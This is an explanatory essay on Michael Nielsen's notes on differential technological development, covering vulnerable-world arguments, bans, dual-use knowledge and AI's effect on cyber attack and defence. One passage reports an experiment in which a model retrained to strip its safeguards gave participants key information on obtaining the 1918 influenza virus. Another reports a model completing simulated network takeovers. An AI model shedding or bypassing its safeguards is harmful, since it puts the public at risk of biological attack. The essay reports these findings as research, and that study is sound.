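# Michael Nielsen's "Notes on Differential Technological Development"

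## What is differential technological development, and why did Nielsen write about it?

Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* is an essay about how a society might steer the invention of new technologies. It examines the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people against other technologies. Bostrom called this differential technological development, or DTD. Nielsen put the essay on his website on 13 January 2024 and added a note on 19 January to sharpen his main complaint, that our civilization gives DTD too little priority. He describes the essay as rough thinking, mostly for his own use, and admits near the end that it contains "better-formulated problems" more than solutions.

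Nielsen is a physicist who worked on quantum computing, open science and artificial intelligence, and is now a research fellow at the Astera Institute, whose motto is "The future, faster." He has some standing to worry about AI because, as he recounts in *Which Future?* (2026), he wrote a book on neural networks that Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, credits with helping to draw him into the field. Nielsen attended OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015, then stopped working on neural networks and declined further involvement with the company. His *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) describes what followed as a personal crisis, because he had devoted his life to science and began to suspect that science itself was the source of the danger.

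The DTD essay was the third set of notes Nielsen published in quick succession. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) appeared on 29 November. It responds to Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, and his "d/acc" programme to accelerate defensive technology without centralizing power. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) followed on 16 December and contains most of what Nielsen has written about surveillance. The DTD notes came four weeks later. He then reworked the material in longer essays: the "wise optimist" piece of 1 December 2024, *ASI existential risk* (2025) in April, and *Which Future?* on 17 February 2026, the text of a talk he had given at Astera on 28 January. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI system that can rapidly learn to do far better than an intelligent human at nearly all intellectual tasks.

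### Bostrom's definitions

Bostrom first stated the idea of differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of the ways humanity might go extinct or permanently lose its prospects. He proposed trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that "ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". For biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

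Bostrom restated the principle in 2019 in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, where he wrote of slowing the "development" of dangerous technologies rather than their "implementation", as he had earlier. He singled out technologies that raise existential risk and added natural hazards to the things worth protecting against. He also extended the principle to technologies that could devastate civilization without ending it. Bostrom treats the two versions as the same idea, though keeping people from using a technology and keeping them from inventing it are rather different policies. In conversation, people often shorten both to "defence before offence", which relies on somebody being able to tell defensive technologies from offensive ones, and much of Nielsen's essay is about how hard that is.

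### Why the order matters

Bostrom argues that even if every possible technology is eventually invented, slowing one of them can still help, because timing matters. Suppose a weapon and its antidote are both invented this century. If the antidote comes first, people will have a defense when the weapon appears. Otherwise, they have to rely on luck and makeshift measures until the antidote arrives, and anything that shortens the wait helps. Nielsen's own example, from December 2024, is whether an effective missile shield exists before or after many countries have intercontinental missiles.

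Bostrom gives another reason for delay. Each technology arrives under particular political conditions, and if civilization is slowly getting better at handling dangerous inventions, it is safer for the worst of them to arrive later. He adds that even people who thought disaster unavoidable would mostly prefer it to happen after they and their loved ones had died.

Nielsen rejects the premise that everything gets invented. In the 2026 essay he argues that the number of possible technologies grows exponentially further up the "technology tree", so almost all of them will never exist, however long people search. Ideas and institutions would then affect which technologies humanity ever gets, as well as the order in which they arrive. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the dangerous technologies are among those nobody will find. The dangerous ones in strong military or commercial demand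 seem the least likely to be overlooked.

Buying time helps when a defence is on its way, but Bostrom concedes that it offers no lasting solution if destruction still has the advantage once technology has matured.

### Vulnerable and friendly worlds

How much this matters depends on how much harm the dangerous technologies could do. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

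He illustrates this with an alternative history called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. It later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Nielsen imagines that a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough instead. Szilard would have wanted to keep this quiet, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If a government shut the physics departments, physicists would wonder why, and some would eventually guess correctly. Scientists abroad would discover the method independently. Once any inventive student could destroy a city, a few hundred people out of billions would presumably do so, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity.

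Nielsen also calculates how little the energy in a nuclear explosion costs, which makes the real world look less secure than one might hope. A one-kilotonne explosion releases a little over 4 trillion joules, which is about $50,000 worth of wholesale electricity. The American B83 bomb costs even less, at about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 dollars, including research and development. Nuclear weapons are hard to get because of the fissile material, not the energy, and as far as anyone knew in 1933, that obstacle might not have existed.

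The *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* turns the story into a general claim: if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". "Devastation" here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition is roughly the world as it is now, and it has three features:

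- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, particularly where countries think their vital security is at stake.
- People have varied motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

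The hypothesis is therefore a conditional one, and Bostrom's remedy is to change the condition, through far stronger policing and global governance.

Nielsen also named the opposite view, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic condition persists. He wanted two interesting positions with a continuum between them, so he didn't define it as the strict logical negation of Bostrom's claim. For example, a technology that was bound to kill a fifth of humanity, with civilization recovering afterwards, would make Bostrom's hypothesis true without making Nielsen's false.

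Nielsen named the friendly view to get people to defend it. He says he implicitly believed it for most of his life, and he regards it as the "incumbent position" among technologists, many of whom have never argued for it. It was a sensible default while even medium-scale destruction was difficult, but he thinks it needs an argument after a century that produced nuclear weapons.

### Recipes for ruin

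Nielsen's term for the black ball is a "recipe for ruin": a simple, cheap, easily followed way to cause catastrophic harm to humanity. In the December 2024 essay, he specifies that an individual or small group with ordinary education and resources could carry it out. This is narrower than Bostrom's hypothesis, which also covers weapons that give an advantage to whichever great power strikes first, small harms that add up because billions of people have reason to commit them, and accidents. Nielsen's later essays tend to treat the recipe and the hypothesis as the same idea, but they differ, because a reader could doubt that recipes for ruin exist and still think the world is vulnerable.

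Nielsen imagines a civilization that lives next to a recipe for ruin without suspecting it. Its planet has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin, inert coat of magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But a little oxygen and an intense spark would ignite the grains. Magnesium burns hot enough to break down the surrounding carbon dioxide, which releases more oxygen and lets the fire spread across the sands. The danger would sound absurd to inhabitants who didn't know the chemistry, though anyone who did could easily start the fire. Nielsen made only a few basic checks on how magnesium oxidizes and how it burns in carbon dioxide, and did not do detailed calculations. The example shows that ignorance can be the main thing protecting a civilization from ruin, but it isn't evidence that Earth is in that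 position.

Our survival so far is much less reassuring than it may seem. Some people argue that if catastrophe were easy to cause, it would have happened by chance already. They have used this reasoning to dismiss ice-nine, the form of ice in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches. Nielsen's reply doesn't make ice-nine likely, but it does weaken the argument. He points out that billions of years of random jostling have tried only an infinitesimal fraction of the possible arrangements of water molecules, and that somebody who understood water deeply would not search at random.

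The laws of physics alone don't determine whether something is a recipe for ruin, either. A pathogen that would wipe out one population might do nothing to another that is already immune. DTD matters here because developing the right defences beforehand can turn a would-be recipe for ruin into an ordinary hazard.

In 2023 Nielsen left the truth of the hypothesis open. Bostrom had also left it open, but added that it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it was false. By December 2024 Nielsen thought that people would probably find recipes for ruin one day if discovery carried on under existing institutions. In 2026 he called their discovery with the help of ASI "very likely". He also decided that "how vulnerable is the world?" was a better question than whether the hypothesis is true or false. He writes that in 1900 the great powers could cause enormous mayhem but could not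 threaten human extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. In 2026 bioengineering puts world-changing destruction plausibly within reach of smaller and poorer actors.

The newer question is more useful because a government can try to reduce a vulnerability that comes in degrees. Nielsen has no scale for measuring it, though, and he says his confidence rests partly on intuition. He suspects that physicists and chemists have a feel, which economists mostly lack, for how much power is hidden in matter.

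### The dispute over bans

Bostrom's 2002 case for DTD starts from the claim that banning dangerous technologies mostly won't work. A feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop, and a ban is very hard to enforce completely, at least where the technology needs no rare materials or large factories. Imperfect regulation might be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but "even a single breach could be terminal" with destructive nanobots that copy themselves in the wild.

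Nielsen finds this "overly dismissive". He notes that the locks on his house won't stop a determined burglar, but he still benefits from them. He points to nuclear power, where public opposition seems to have stopped or long delayed certain kinds of reactor, without any law against them, by making them too expensive to develop. A critic could say that those designs therefore never had large commercial potential, but Nielsen replies that commercial potential isn't fixed and that public sentiment can change it drastically. His other example concerns the spread of a technology. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and from 2018 the United States used this to restrict what China could buy. Nielsen guesses that a rival might need well over a decade to catch up.

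These are good examples of slowing a technology down, but reactors and chip machines both depend on large industrial plants, the case Bostrom had set aside. We can learn little from them about something a small team could make in a rented laboratory. The same is true of Nielsen's remark, in the Buterin notes, that humans are "actually quite good" at giving up dangerous technologies such as asbestos, the pesticide DDT and the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer. People gave those up after the harm was apparent. They could wait that long because the harm grew with the amount in use.

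Two scenarios in Bostrom's 2019 paper help show where he and Nielsen are each right. In one, five semi-skilled people working for a year can build a single bulky bomb of a few kilotonnes. In the other, they can produce a pathogen in that time, and one release can kill billions. Suppose a ban foils 99 in every 100 attempts, and 100 groups try independently. On average, one succeeds. With the bomb, that means one explosion instead of a hundred, so the ban, like Nielsen's lock, has worked well. With the pathogen, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one group succeeds, which is enough to kill billions.

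So Nielsen is right about dangers whose harm adds up incident by incident, and Bostrom is right about those that spread by themselves after a single release. Even for dangers that spread by themselves, a ban that some people evade can be worth having if it delays release until a defence is ready. Bostrom accepts this. In his 2019 paper, he supports "limited curtailments" of research, such as research on laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that could make bomb material easier to produce. On this point the two are closer than Nielsen's criticism of Bostrom's 2002 paper suggests.

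A more recent case concerns pathogens. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules, and some scientists believe that immune systems would fail to recognize them. Nielsen reports that many of the researchers working towards mirror life jointly explained the danger in the journal *Science* and publicly abandoned the work. Their restraint is valuable while the work needs rare expertise, but would be much less so if any competent laboratory could do it.

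The hardest case is what Nielsen calls a "dominant" recipe for ruin, one that is extremely difficult to defend against, no matter what other technologies exist. He thinks an easily made, self-replicating "grey goo" could plausibly be one. Developing defences first doesn't help if no defence is possible, so he concludes that the only protection may be to suppress the branch of science that leads there. That suppression would have to be close to the watertight ban that Bostrom, in 2002, had thought exceedingly difficult to achieve.

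## Can anyone tell in advance which technologies protect and which endanger?

When Nielsen discussed doubtful cases of DTD with well-informed people, they often told him the answer was clear, but they disagreed about what it was. For example, some said brain-computer interfaces were obviously defensive, while others said they were obviously offensive.

### Five disputed cases

One of Nielsen's examples is a nuclear force that can retaliate after an enemy strikes first. It seems offensive because it allows one country to devastate another, but it also seems defensive because countries keep such forces to deter others from ever using nuclear weapons. Nielsen thinks whether it is offensive or defensive may depend on the country's institutions, its doctrine on the use of force, its relations with other countries, and how easily it could use the same weapons to strike first.

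Even a missile shield, which destroys nothing except missiles, can be hard to classify. When Ronald Reagan proposed one for the United States in the "Star Wars" programme, many analysts thought it would make nuclear war more likely. Each superpower held back from attacking because the other could retaliate. With a working shield, the United States would have had less to fear from retaliation and might have been readier to attack. The Soviet Union might also have responded to the shield in a surprising and badly thought-out way.

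Supporters of brain-computer interfaces hope the devices will amplify human thinking and put people on a more equal footing with future ASIs. The devices could also give companies, governments or hackers a way to influence or even dominate their users. Nielsen thinks a lot depends on choices that designers make early on, such as who owns the devices, how secure they are and whether open-source versions exist. By 2026 he also worried that the interfaces would speed up the technology race, and he could not tell whether they would make the basic problem better or worse.

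Vaccines are the clearest of the five, and Nielsen tends to count them as protective. But a government could withhold a vaccine from a group it wanted to harm, or vaccinate its own side before spreading a disease. He compares this to accounts of invaders who deliberately infected native populations with smallpox and relied on their own immunity.

Many people see geoengineering, or deliberately altering the Earth's climate, as a protection against global warming. In 2019, Bostrom gave it as an example of a technology not to develop, at least in forms that would let random individuals drastically change the climate on their own. Alan Robock, an expert on particles in the stratosphere, has warned that it could disrupt the Indian monsoon and so threaten the food supply of a considerable part of the world's population.

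The disagreements have different causes. With vaccines and brain-computer interfaces, people mostly argue about who has the technology. A vaccine is protective if everybody can get it, but could be part of a weapon if it were reserved for one army. Whether the missile shield protects depends on how a rival responds, which nobody could learn by inspecting the interceptors, and on what other technologies exist when it is built. A shield built before anyone had long-range missiles would not have upset any nuclear balance. With geoengineering, people also don't know enough about the physical side effects. Scientists can learn more about those through research, but they can't learn much that way about what a government will intend thirty years from now.

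Nielsen admits that some of these concerns may look like "pedantic nitpicking", but he cares about them because funders increasingly pay for work on the grounds that it is DTD. If they misjudge it, they may create more problems than they solve. He thinks this may already have happened with some AI safety research, which plausibly sped up ASI.

### Superintelligence as a protective technology

In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting. He accepted that it was dangerous, but thought humanity would have to face the danger eventually, and that getting superintelligence early would reduce other risks. It could advise on policy, and it would speed up nanotechnology, which would shorten the time between inventing dangerous self-replicating machines and deploying defences against them. He thought getting nanotechnology first would do little to make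 superintelligence safer.

Nielsen suspects that few people today would call work on ASI DTD. In 2002 many people worried publicly about nanotechnology and fewer about ASI, and by 2024 the reverse was true. He wonders whether people call a technology protective mainly because it addresses the danger they happen to be thinking about. He also objects that it is "not obvious at all" that ASI would shorten the gap, because if ASI helps offence more than defence, it makes the situation worse.

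To illustrate their disagreement, suppose that without ASI a dangerous technology arrives in year 10 and the defence against it in year 14.

| Invented scenario | Attack arrives | Defence arrives | Years exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ASI | Year 10 | Year 14 | 4 |
| ASI halves both times | Year 5 | Year 7 | 2 |
| ASI helps the attack more | Year 4 | Year 10 | 6 |
| ASI halves research time only | Year 5 | Year 10 | 5 |

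If ASI halves both times, the gap falls from 4 years to 2, as Bostrom hoped. If it brings the attack forward to year 4 and the defence only to year 10, people are exposed for 6 years, even though they get the defence sooner than they would have without ASI. The change in the gap depends on how many years ASI saves on each side. An ASI that doubled the speed of the attack and made the defence only 1.6 times as fast would still narrow the gap slightly, to 3.75 years, because the defence was further off to begin with. So Nielsen's objection is right if "helped more" means more years saved, but not if it means a bigger proportional speed-up.

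The last row of the table is the most troubling for Bostrom's side. Here the defence needs 8 years of research and then 6 years of testing, manufacture and distribution, while the attacker can use the invention as soon as it works. The gap grows even though ASI helps both kinds of research equally. Nielsen made the same point without numbers in 2026, when he wrote that society often defends itself at the speed of institutional change, and that starting a fire is much easier than defending against one.

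A formal model in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives the opposite result. It assumes that large organizations get new capabilities *T* years before small ones, and it compares the safe capabilities of the large with the offensive capabilities of the small. If science grows at a rate *g* per year, large organizations have (1 + *g*)^*T* times as many capabilities as small ones. With a hypothetical lag of 20 years, they have 1.8 times as many when science grows at 3 per cent a year, and 3.2 times as many when it grows at 6 per cent. Faster science therefore improves the ratio of safe to offensive capabilities, even if most discoveries are offensive. The benefit shrinks if AI gives small organizations some of the capabilities that only large ones would normally have, and it disappears if AI gives them all of those capabilities.

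The model's main weakness is its assumption that the lag is fixed. If AI doubled growth to 6 per cent but also cut the lag from 20 years to 8, the factor would be 1.6, which is worse than before AI. The ratio also treats capabilities as interchangeable, so it could keep improving even if there were no defence against one particular pathogen, which would be enough for a recipe for ruin. Finally, the model leaves out hostile states because it counts only the offensive capabilities of small organizations.

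Despite his objection, Nielsen was "gradually coming to think it at least plausible" that developing ASI and using it for DTD would be essential, which unsettled him. The two views are compatible. Suppose other people build ASI whatever the defenders do, so the attack comes in year 4. If the defenders use ASI, they have their defence in year 10 instead of year 14, and are exposed for 6 years instead of 10. That is a good reason to use ASI for defence once it exists, but not a reason to build it sooner.

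### Attempts to make the category usable

Nielsen says he has no strong, satisfying conclusion. He thinks some current technologies are clearly examples of differential technological development (DTD), such as flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft engineering. But people introduced the term to help with long-run bets on new technologies, where the answer is often very complicated. He is tempted to give up on such foresight and deal with problems as they become imminent, but he recommends that people regularly re-evaluate whether a line of work is DTD, using independent judgements from diverse sources. He also suggests trying prediction markets, in which people bet on future outcomes, and studying which past technologies had surprising consequences.

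Even the clear case needs this sort of review. Asbestos was a flame-retardant building material too.

The most systematic attempt to define the category came before his essay. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, looked at how technologies change the risks from one another. One of the co-authors supplies examples in a chapter of his own, Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*. The four categories that Sandbrink and colleagues use are:

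- **Risk-increasing technologies**, which harm society insidiously or could cause a catastrophe.
- **Safety technologies**, which reduce the harm by modifying the risky technology, as carbon capture does for a fossil-fuel power plant.
- **Defensive technologies**, which reduce the risk without modifying the risky technology. Sandberg's examples are seat belts and airbags.
- **Substitute technologies**, which give similar benefits with less risk, as clean energy does when it replaces fossil fuels.

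These labels are better than "defensive" and "offensive", because people who use them have to name the danger they have in mind. They can agree that a missile shield is defensive with respect to missiles, then discuss how it affects the risk of war. The boundaries are still unclear. It isn't obvious why seat belts count as leaving the car unmodified while carbon capture counts as modifying the power plant, and a retaliatory nuclear force doesn't fit well in any category. Labels also go out of date. Manufacturers switched from ammonia to CFCs in refrigerators partly because CFCs were safer for the household, so CFCs were once a substitute technology. Then they damaged the ozone layer, and Sandberg now gives their replacements as an example of substitutes.

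The categories can't be used to predict which technologies will protect and which will endanger, and Sandbrink and colleagues don't claim that they can. They write that DTD requires people to anticipate or identify impacts and to influence the timing of technologies, and that both are "sometimes viable". In their first abstract, they called DTD a "responsible innovation principle". In the December 2023 revision, they more modestly called it "one lens" for finding options, which others then have to assess more broadly. They also point out that DTD can be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology. Low-emission energy is an example, because it now takes little foresight to see what it protects against.

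Sandberg's chapter deals with the forecasting problem more directly and begins with embarrassing failed predictions. When asked whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, Hiram Maxim replied that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Pyotr Ufimtsev worked in the Soviet Union on surfaces that don't reflect radar. He was told the work had no significant military or economic value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in the stealth bomber project.

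Sandberg thinks people are better at foreseeing a danger when it follows from a technology's defining feature. Physicists could foresee that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than conventional ones because nuclear reactions release much more energy than chemical ones. Smooth trends also help people predict, as with the falling cost of reading DNA, which suggests that keeping a genome private will eventually be almost impossible. When a technology spreads slowly, as cars did, people can watch its effects and add protection as they go.

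Nielsen thinks differential technological development (DTD) is most promising when the protective technology acts directly on the problem and people can agree on whether it has worked. His best example is encryption. Quantum computers will eventually be able to break nearly all current encryption systems, so Google, the US National Security Agency and others are trying to deploy resistant systems first. Sandberg concedes that DTD is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and mixed. This includes superintelligence, which is about as general-purpose as a technology can be. He reports the argument that humanity should move to safe superintelligence quickly because every year in its present vulnerable state carries some risk, but he does not settle whether the argument is correct.

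So the two works answer Nielsen's objection for narrow technologies with a known target, but mostly support it for the long-run bets that worried him.

Sandberg also favours having many evaluators because a protective project that needs only one funder can survive the mistakes of all the others. This argument assumes that the project really is protective. Suppose ten funders each have an independent 10 per cent chance of mistaking a harmful project for a protective one. If any of them can go ahead alone, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one does. If the project needs a majority, the chance is far below one in a thousand. Sandberg and others call this danger the unilateralist's curse, and he wants people to pool their information. For Nielsen's independent reviews to help with something like geoengineering, the reviewers would have to compare notes before anyone acted, and a lone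 enthusiast would have to accept the result.

*Beyond Defensive Technology*, a forum post that cites Nielsen's essay, raises the idea of designing technologies to work only when someone is using them for defence. This would stop an owner from turning a weapon on someone else, but a missile shield already works only against incoming missiles and might still encourage its owner to attack.

### Deep understanding is dual use

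In 2026 Nielsen argued that the difficulty of telling protective technologies from dangerous ones begins before anyone has invented anything. His example is Evo 2, an AI model from the Arc Institute, trained on roughly 128,000 genomes. For safety, its developers excluded viruses that infect organisms with complex cells, including humans. The model performs very badly on human viruses, but Nielsen doesn't consider this a serious approach to safety. The developers released the model openly, so other people can modify it, and researchers in fields such as gene therapy have good reasons to want the missing knowledge.

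Nielsen argues that knowledge of how biology works is neither good nor bad in itself. People who can control a system well enough to improve the outcome can very often use the same control to make it worse. "A deep enough understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use," he writes, meaning it can serve both helpful and harmful ends. Quantum mechanics helped produce semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but it also underpinned nuclear weapons. He finds it hard to see how humanity could have had only the benefits.

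Nielsen calls this a heuristic and admits that it doesn't apply directly to nuclear weapons, which depend on a sudden chain reaction and not on turning some dial the other way. He thinks that whether deeper understanding produces more good than harm is an empirical question about our universe that logic can't settle. So far, the good and the bad have been thoroughly mixed.

The argument is strong against sorting basic research into safe and dangerous kinds, but weaker against sorting finished products that way. The chemistry of combustion helps both arsonists and firefighters, but a sprinkler is hard to use for arson. Nielsen's preferred model of protection, fire safety, relies on this difference. People made buildings safer with better materials, fire codes and alarms, rather than making matches safe, and by 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety.

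### Measuring attack and defence in cybersecurity

If the balance is an empirical question, researchers can try to measure it, and some have begun to do so for AI in cybersecurity. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains that the "offense-defense balance" compares how much each side must invest to win.

Experts have tended to think that AI helps cyberattackers more than defenders. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) combined benchmarks, a literature review and a survey, and found that AI was better at attack than defence, though the experts surveyed expected the gap to narrow. The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes changes in the balance between attack and defence as significant and hard to measure, and its experts thought recent advances would probably favour attackers in the near term. Researchers at CSET,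 a Georgetown University research centre, concluded that there is no single answer to whether AI favours attackers or defenders.

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, had the same AI model attack and defend at once. In each of 23 matches, two teams received identical vulnerable computers and had 15 minutes. Each team had one agent to protect its own machine and another to break into the opponent's. The defending agents patched at least one flaw in 54.3 per cent of their 46 attempts, and the attacking agents gained access in 28.3 per cent of theirs, a statistically significant difference.

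The defenders' advantage disappeared when the researchers used stricter definitions of success. Defenders patched a flaw and kept the service fully available in 23.9 per cent of attempts. In 15.2 per cent, they did both and no intruder got in. Neither figure differs significantly from the attackers' success rate, even though the defenders started with the administrator's password and the attackers had only an address. So even in a controlled contest, whether defenders had an advantage depended on whether patching one flaw counts as a defence.

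In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave selected American organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, through Project Glasswing. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Thomas Mosk (2026) compared 13 of these organizations with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's rules excluded. He counted the software flaws each disclosed monthly from October 2025 to September 2026 and estimated how much the Glasswing group's disclosures rose relative to the Chinese firms'.

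Disclosures of flaws rose by about 120 per cent, or some 36 more per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150 per cent. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. Afterwards, this share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. When Mosk used large non-Chinese firms for comparison, over a shorter period, disclosures rose by about 40 per cent.

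In the comparison with non-Chinese firms, the share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell because more flaws were disclosed, while the number exploited did not change. So the extra disclosures don't seem to have helped attackers, which was a real danger, but this isn't evidence that attacks became rarer. Mosk also can't observe how many flaws remain undiscovered or whether users installed the fixes.

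The same AI model could also carry out attacks. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, it completed a simulated takeover of a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. Mosk's results therefore describe what happens when defenders get a dual-use tool first, which is also the assumption in the model of faster science. The defenders' lead may be short, since the institute found that the best Chinese models performed on cyber tasks like American models released four to seven months earlier.

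The protection was uneven. Independent researchers who are paid for the flaws they find had no access to the model, and those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code now had to compete with it. This second group reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software, so some of the benefit reached firms that never had the model.

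## Why does society underinvest in some kinds of safety, and what could change that?

Even when everybody agrees that a technology protects people, nobody may want to pay for it. Nielsen explains this with the "safety loop", the feedback by which a visible harm leads people to make a technology safer.

In a market, people tend to stop buying a product when they can see that it hurt them. The maker loses money, so it finds and fixes the fault, and its competitors check their own products to avoid the same losses. Eventually companies expect this feedback and test for danger before they sell anything. Nielsen thinks this process, often with some help from regulators, is why food and toys are mostly safe from the start.

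### The Comet

Nielsen's main example is the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, which entered service in May 1952. In his telling, three Comets crashed in the first year, sales never recovered, and rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer jets.

The accident record is more complicated. *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, lists three Comets that broke up in flight: near Calcutta in May 1953, off Elba in January 1954 and near Naples that April. The break-ups killed 99 people over almost two years of service, and the official inquiry blamed the first on a thunderstorm.

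The right fix also took a while. After Elba, de Havilland modified the aircraft to address every cause its engineers could think of, but they didn't consider metal fatigue in the fuselage. Comets returned to service on 23 March 1954, and the Naples aircraft broke up just over two weeks later. Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly pressurized the cabin to simulate flights. It failed after 3,060 cycles, including the real flights it had already made, though de Havilland had aimed for 10,000. The company's own test fuselage had lasted 16,000, but engineers had earlier pressurized it to twice the normal level, which happened to strengthen the metal at the window corners. British regulators later required companies to do fatigue tests on a fresh cabin.

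Much of this loop operated outside the market. The Royal Navy recovered wreckage, government engineers ran the tank test, and a public inquiry reported on the cause. De Havilland published what it had learned, which helped its competitors. Nielsen wrote in 2024 that the Comet was discontinued, but a redesigned version, the Comet 4, entered service in 1958 and flew with airlines until 1980. By then the Boeing 707 and Douglas DC-8 dominated the market, according to the Science Museum's *Section of upper fuselage of Comet G-ALYP showing fatigue cracks*.

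In February 2026 Nielsen blamed the Comet crashes on the plane's square windows. He corrected this on 16 March, after a reader, Soren Bjornstad, told him it was a myth. The correction is right about where the known failures began. The Elba aircraft failed at an opening in the roof for a direction-finding aerial, and the tank fuselage failed at an escape hatch. Nobody found where the Naples failure started. But the window corners were weak points too, and De Havilland's test fuselage eventually cracked at one, after its 16,000 cycles.

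Airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years. Nielsen once asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what he would change if he could change anything. He said he would turn the passenger seats backwards, which would be very slightly safer, but airlines won't because passengers hate it. Nielsen takes this as a sign of how thoroughly the industry has dealt with the larger dangers. It also suggests that the market supplies safety only up to the point where customers stop wanting it.

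### Where the loop breaks

The feedback loop works poorly when harm is delayed, hard to measure, spread thinly over many people, or falls on somebody other than the buyer. Nielsen thinks it is too simple to call such cases "externalities", as economists often do, because that term means harms that a sale imposes on third parties. Cigarettes and added sugar harm their buyers, but so slowly that the feedback is weak.

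The switch from ammonia to CFCs in refrigerators shows the loop working and then failing. Ammonia sometimes leaked and killed people, so customers could see the danger and manufacturers responded. People took decades to understand that CFCs damaged the ozone layer. Even then, a buyer had little reason to pay more for a harmless refrigerator, because one refrigerator made almost no difference. Governments had to close the loop with the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, under which the world phased out CFCs. Manufacturers replaced them with HFCs.

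The market still helped. Du Pont, the largest maker of CFCs, had begun looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier. After some hesitation it supported the switch to HFCs, of which it would be a major seller, and other manufacturers followed. Nielsen wonders whether the treaties would have succeeded if Du Pont had fought them. The ozone layer is therefore a fairly encouraging precedent for problems where a big company can profit from the solution. It is less encouraging for ASI, because it's hard to see what the equivalent of HFCs would be.

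Nielsen calls safety "non-market" when companies have no short-term commercial interest in supplying it. Seat-belt laws are an example, since many car makers long opposed them. He notes that people have built non-market safety loops before, for nuclear weapons, acid rain and the ozone layer, and that people respond better when they expect a worse threat. But this requires them to agree on the threat, and they don't agree about ASI.

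### The Strong Alignment Problem

AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean making an AI system reliably pursue goals that are good for people. Nielsen thinks this is too narrow. His Strong Alignment Problem is "aligning a liberal society so it strongly prioritizes DTD, while preserving liberal values". He considered writing "absolutely prioritizes", but feared that absolute priority would lead to a culture that put safety above everything and suffered for it in the long run.

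Nielsen's case rests partly on what he calls the stability problem, which is that aligning one AI system does nothing to align the systems other people build. A model that takes an enormous team to build today may take only a small one in a few years. Armies and criminals may not want the same restraints, and anyone who can modify a model may be able to remove them. Nielsen cites a 2023 experiment in which Kevin Esvelt's group asked participants to use an AI model to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The ordinary version usually refused to help, but a version the researchers had retrained for a few hundred dollars to remove its restraints gave some participants nearly all the key information. They could have found it in other ways, though perhaps more slowly.

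He also argues that alignment work speeds up the race to build ASI. An AI model that follows instructions and doesn't insult people is a better product, so it brings in money for developing more powerful models. He uses a simple model to show how commercial interests can capture much of the research field even if everyone in it is sincere. Suppose 10,000 people work on AI safety, and 1,000 of them happen to work on things that suit the companies. If the companies hire 300 people, they will hire them from that 1,000. The other 9,000 will tend to struggle for funding.

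Nielsen says a solution to the Strong Alignment Problem would include a solution to the ordinary one, because alignment work is an example of DTD. This is in tension with his view that much alignment work is making things worse. A society that took DTD seriously would have to decide which alignment research to support, and the previous section showed how hard such decisions are.

By 2026 Nielsen had dropped DTD from the definition. He now asks how a civilization can supply enough safety to flourish and defend itself while preserving humane values. The new definition doesn't require classifying technologies, but it is much vaguer. In 2024 he had considered a similar version, about keeping overall risks manageable, and called it "interestingly vacuous".

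### Replies to the argument about alignment work

The best-known defence of the work Nielsen criticizes is Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), published a year before Nielsen's DTD essay. In it, Christiano explained why he had worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI. With this method, people rate an AI model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that people rate highly.

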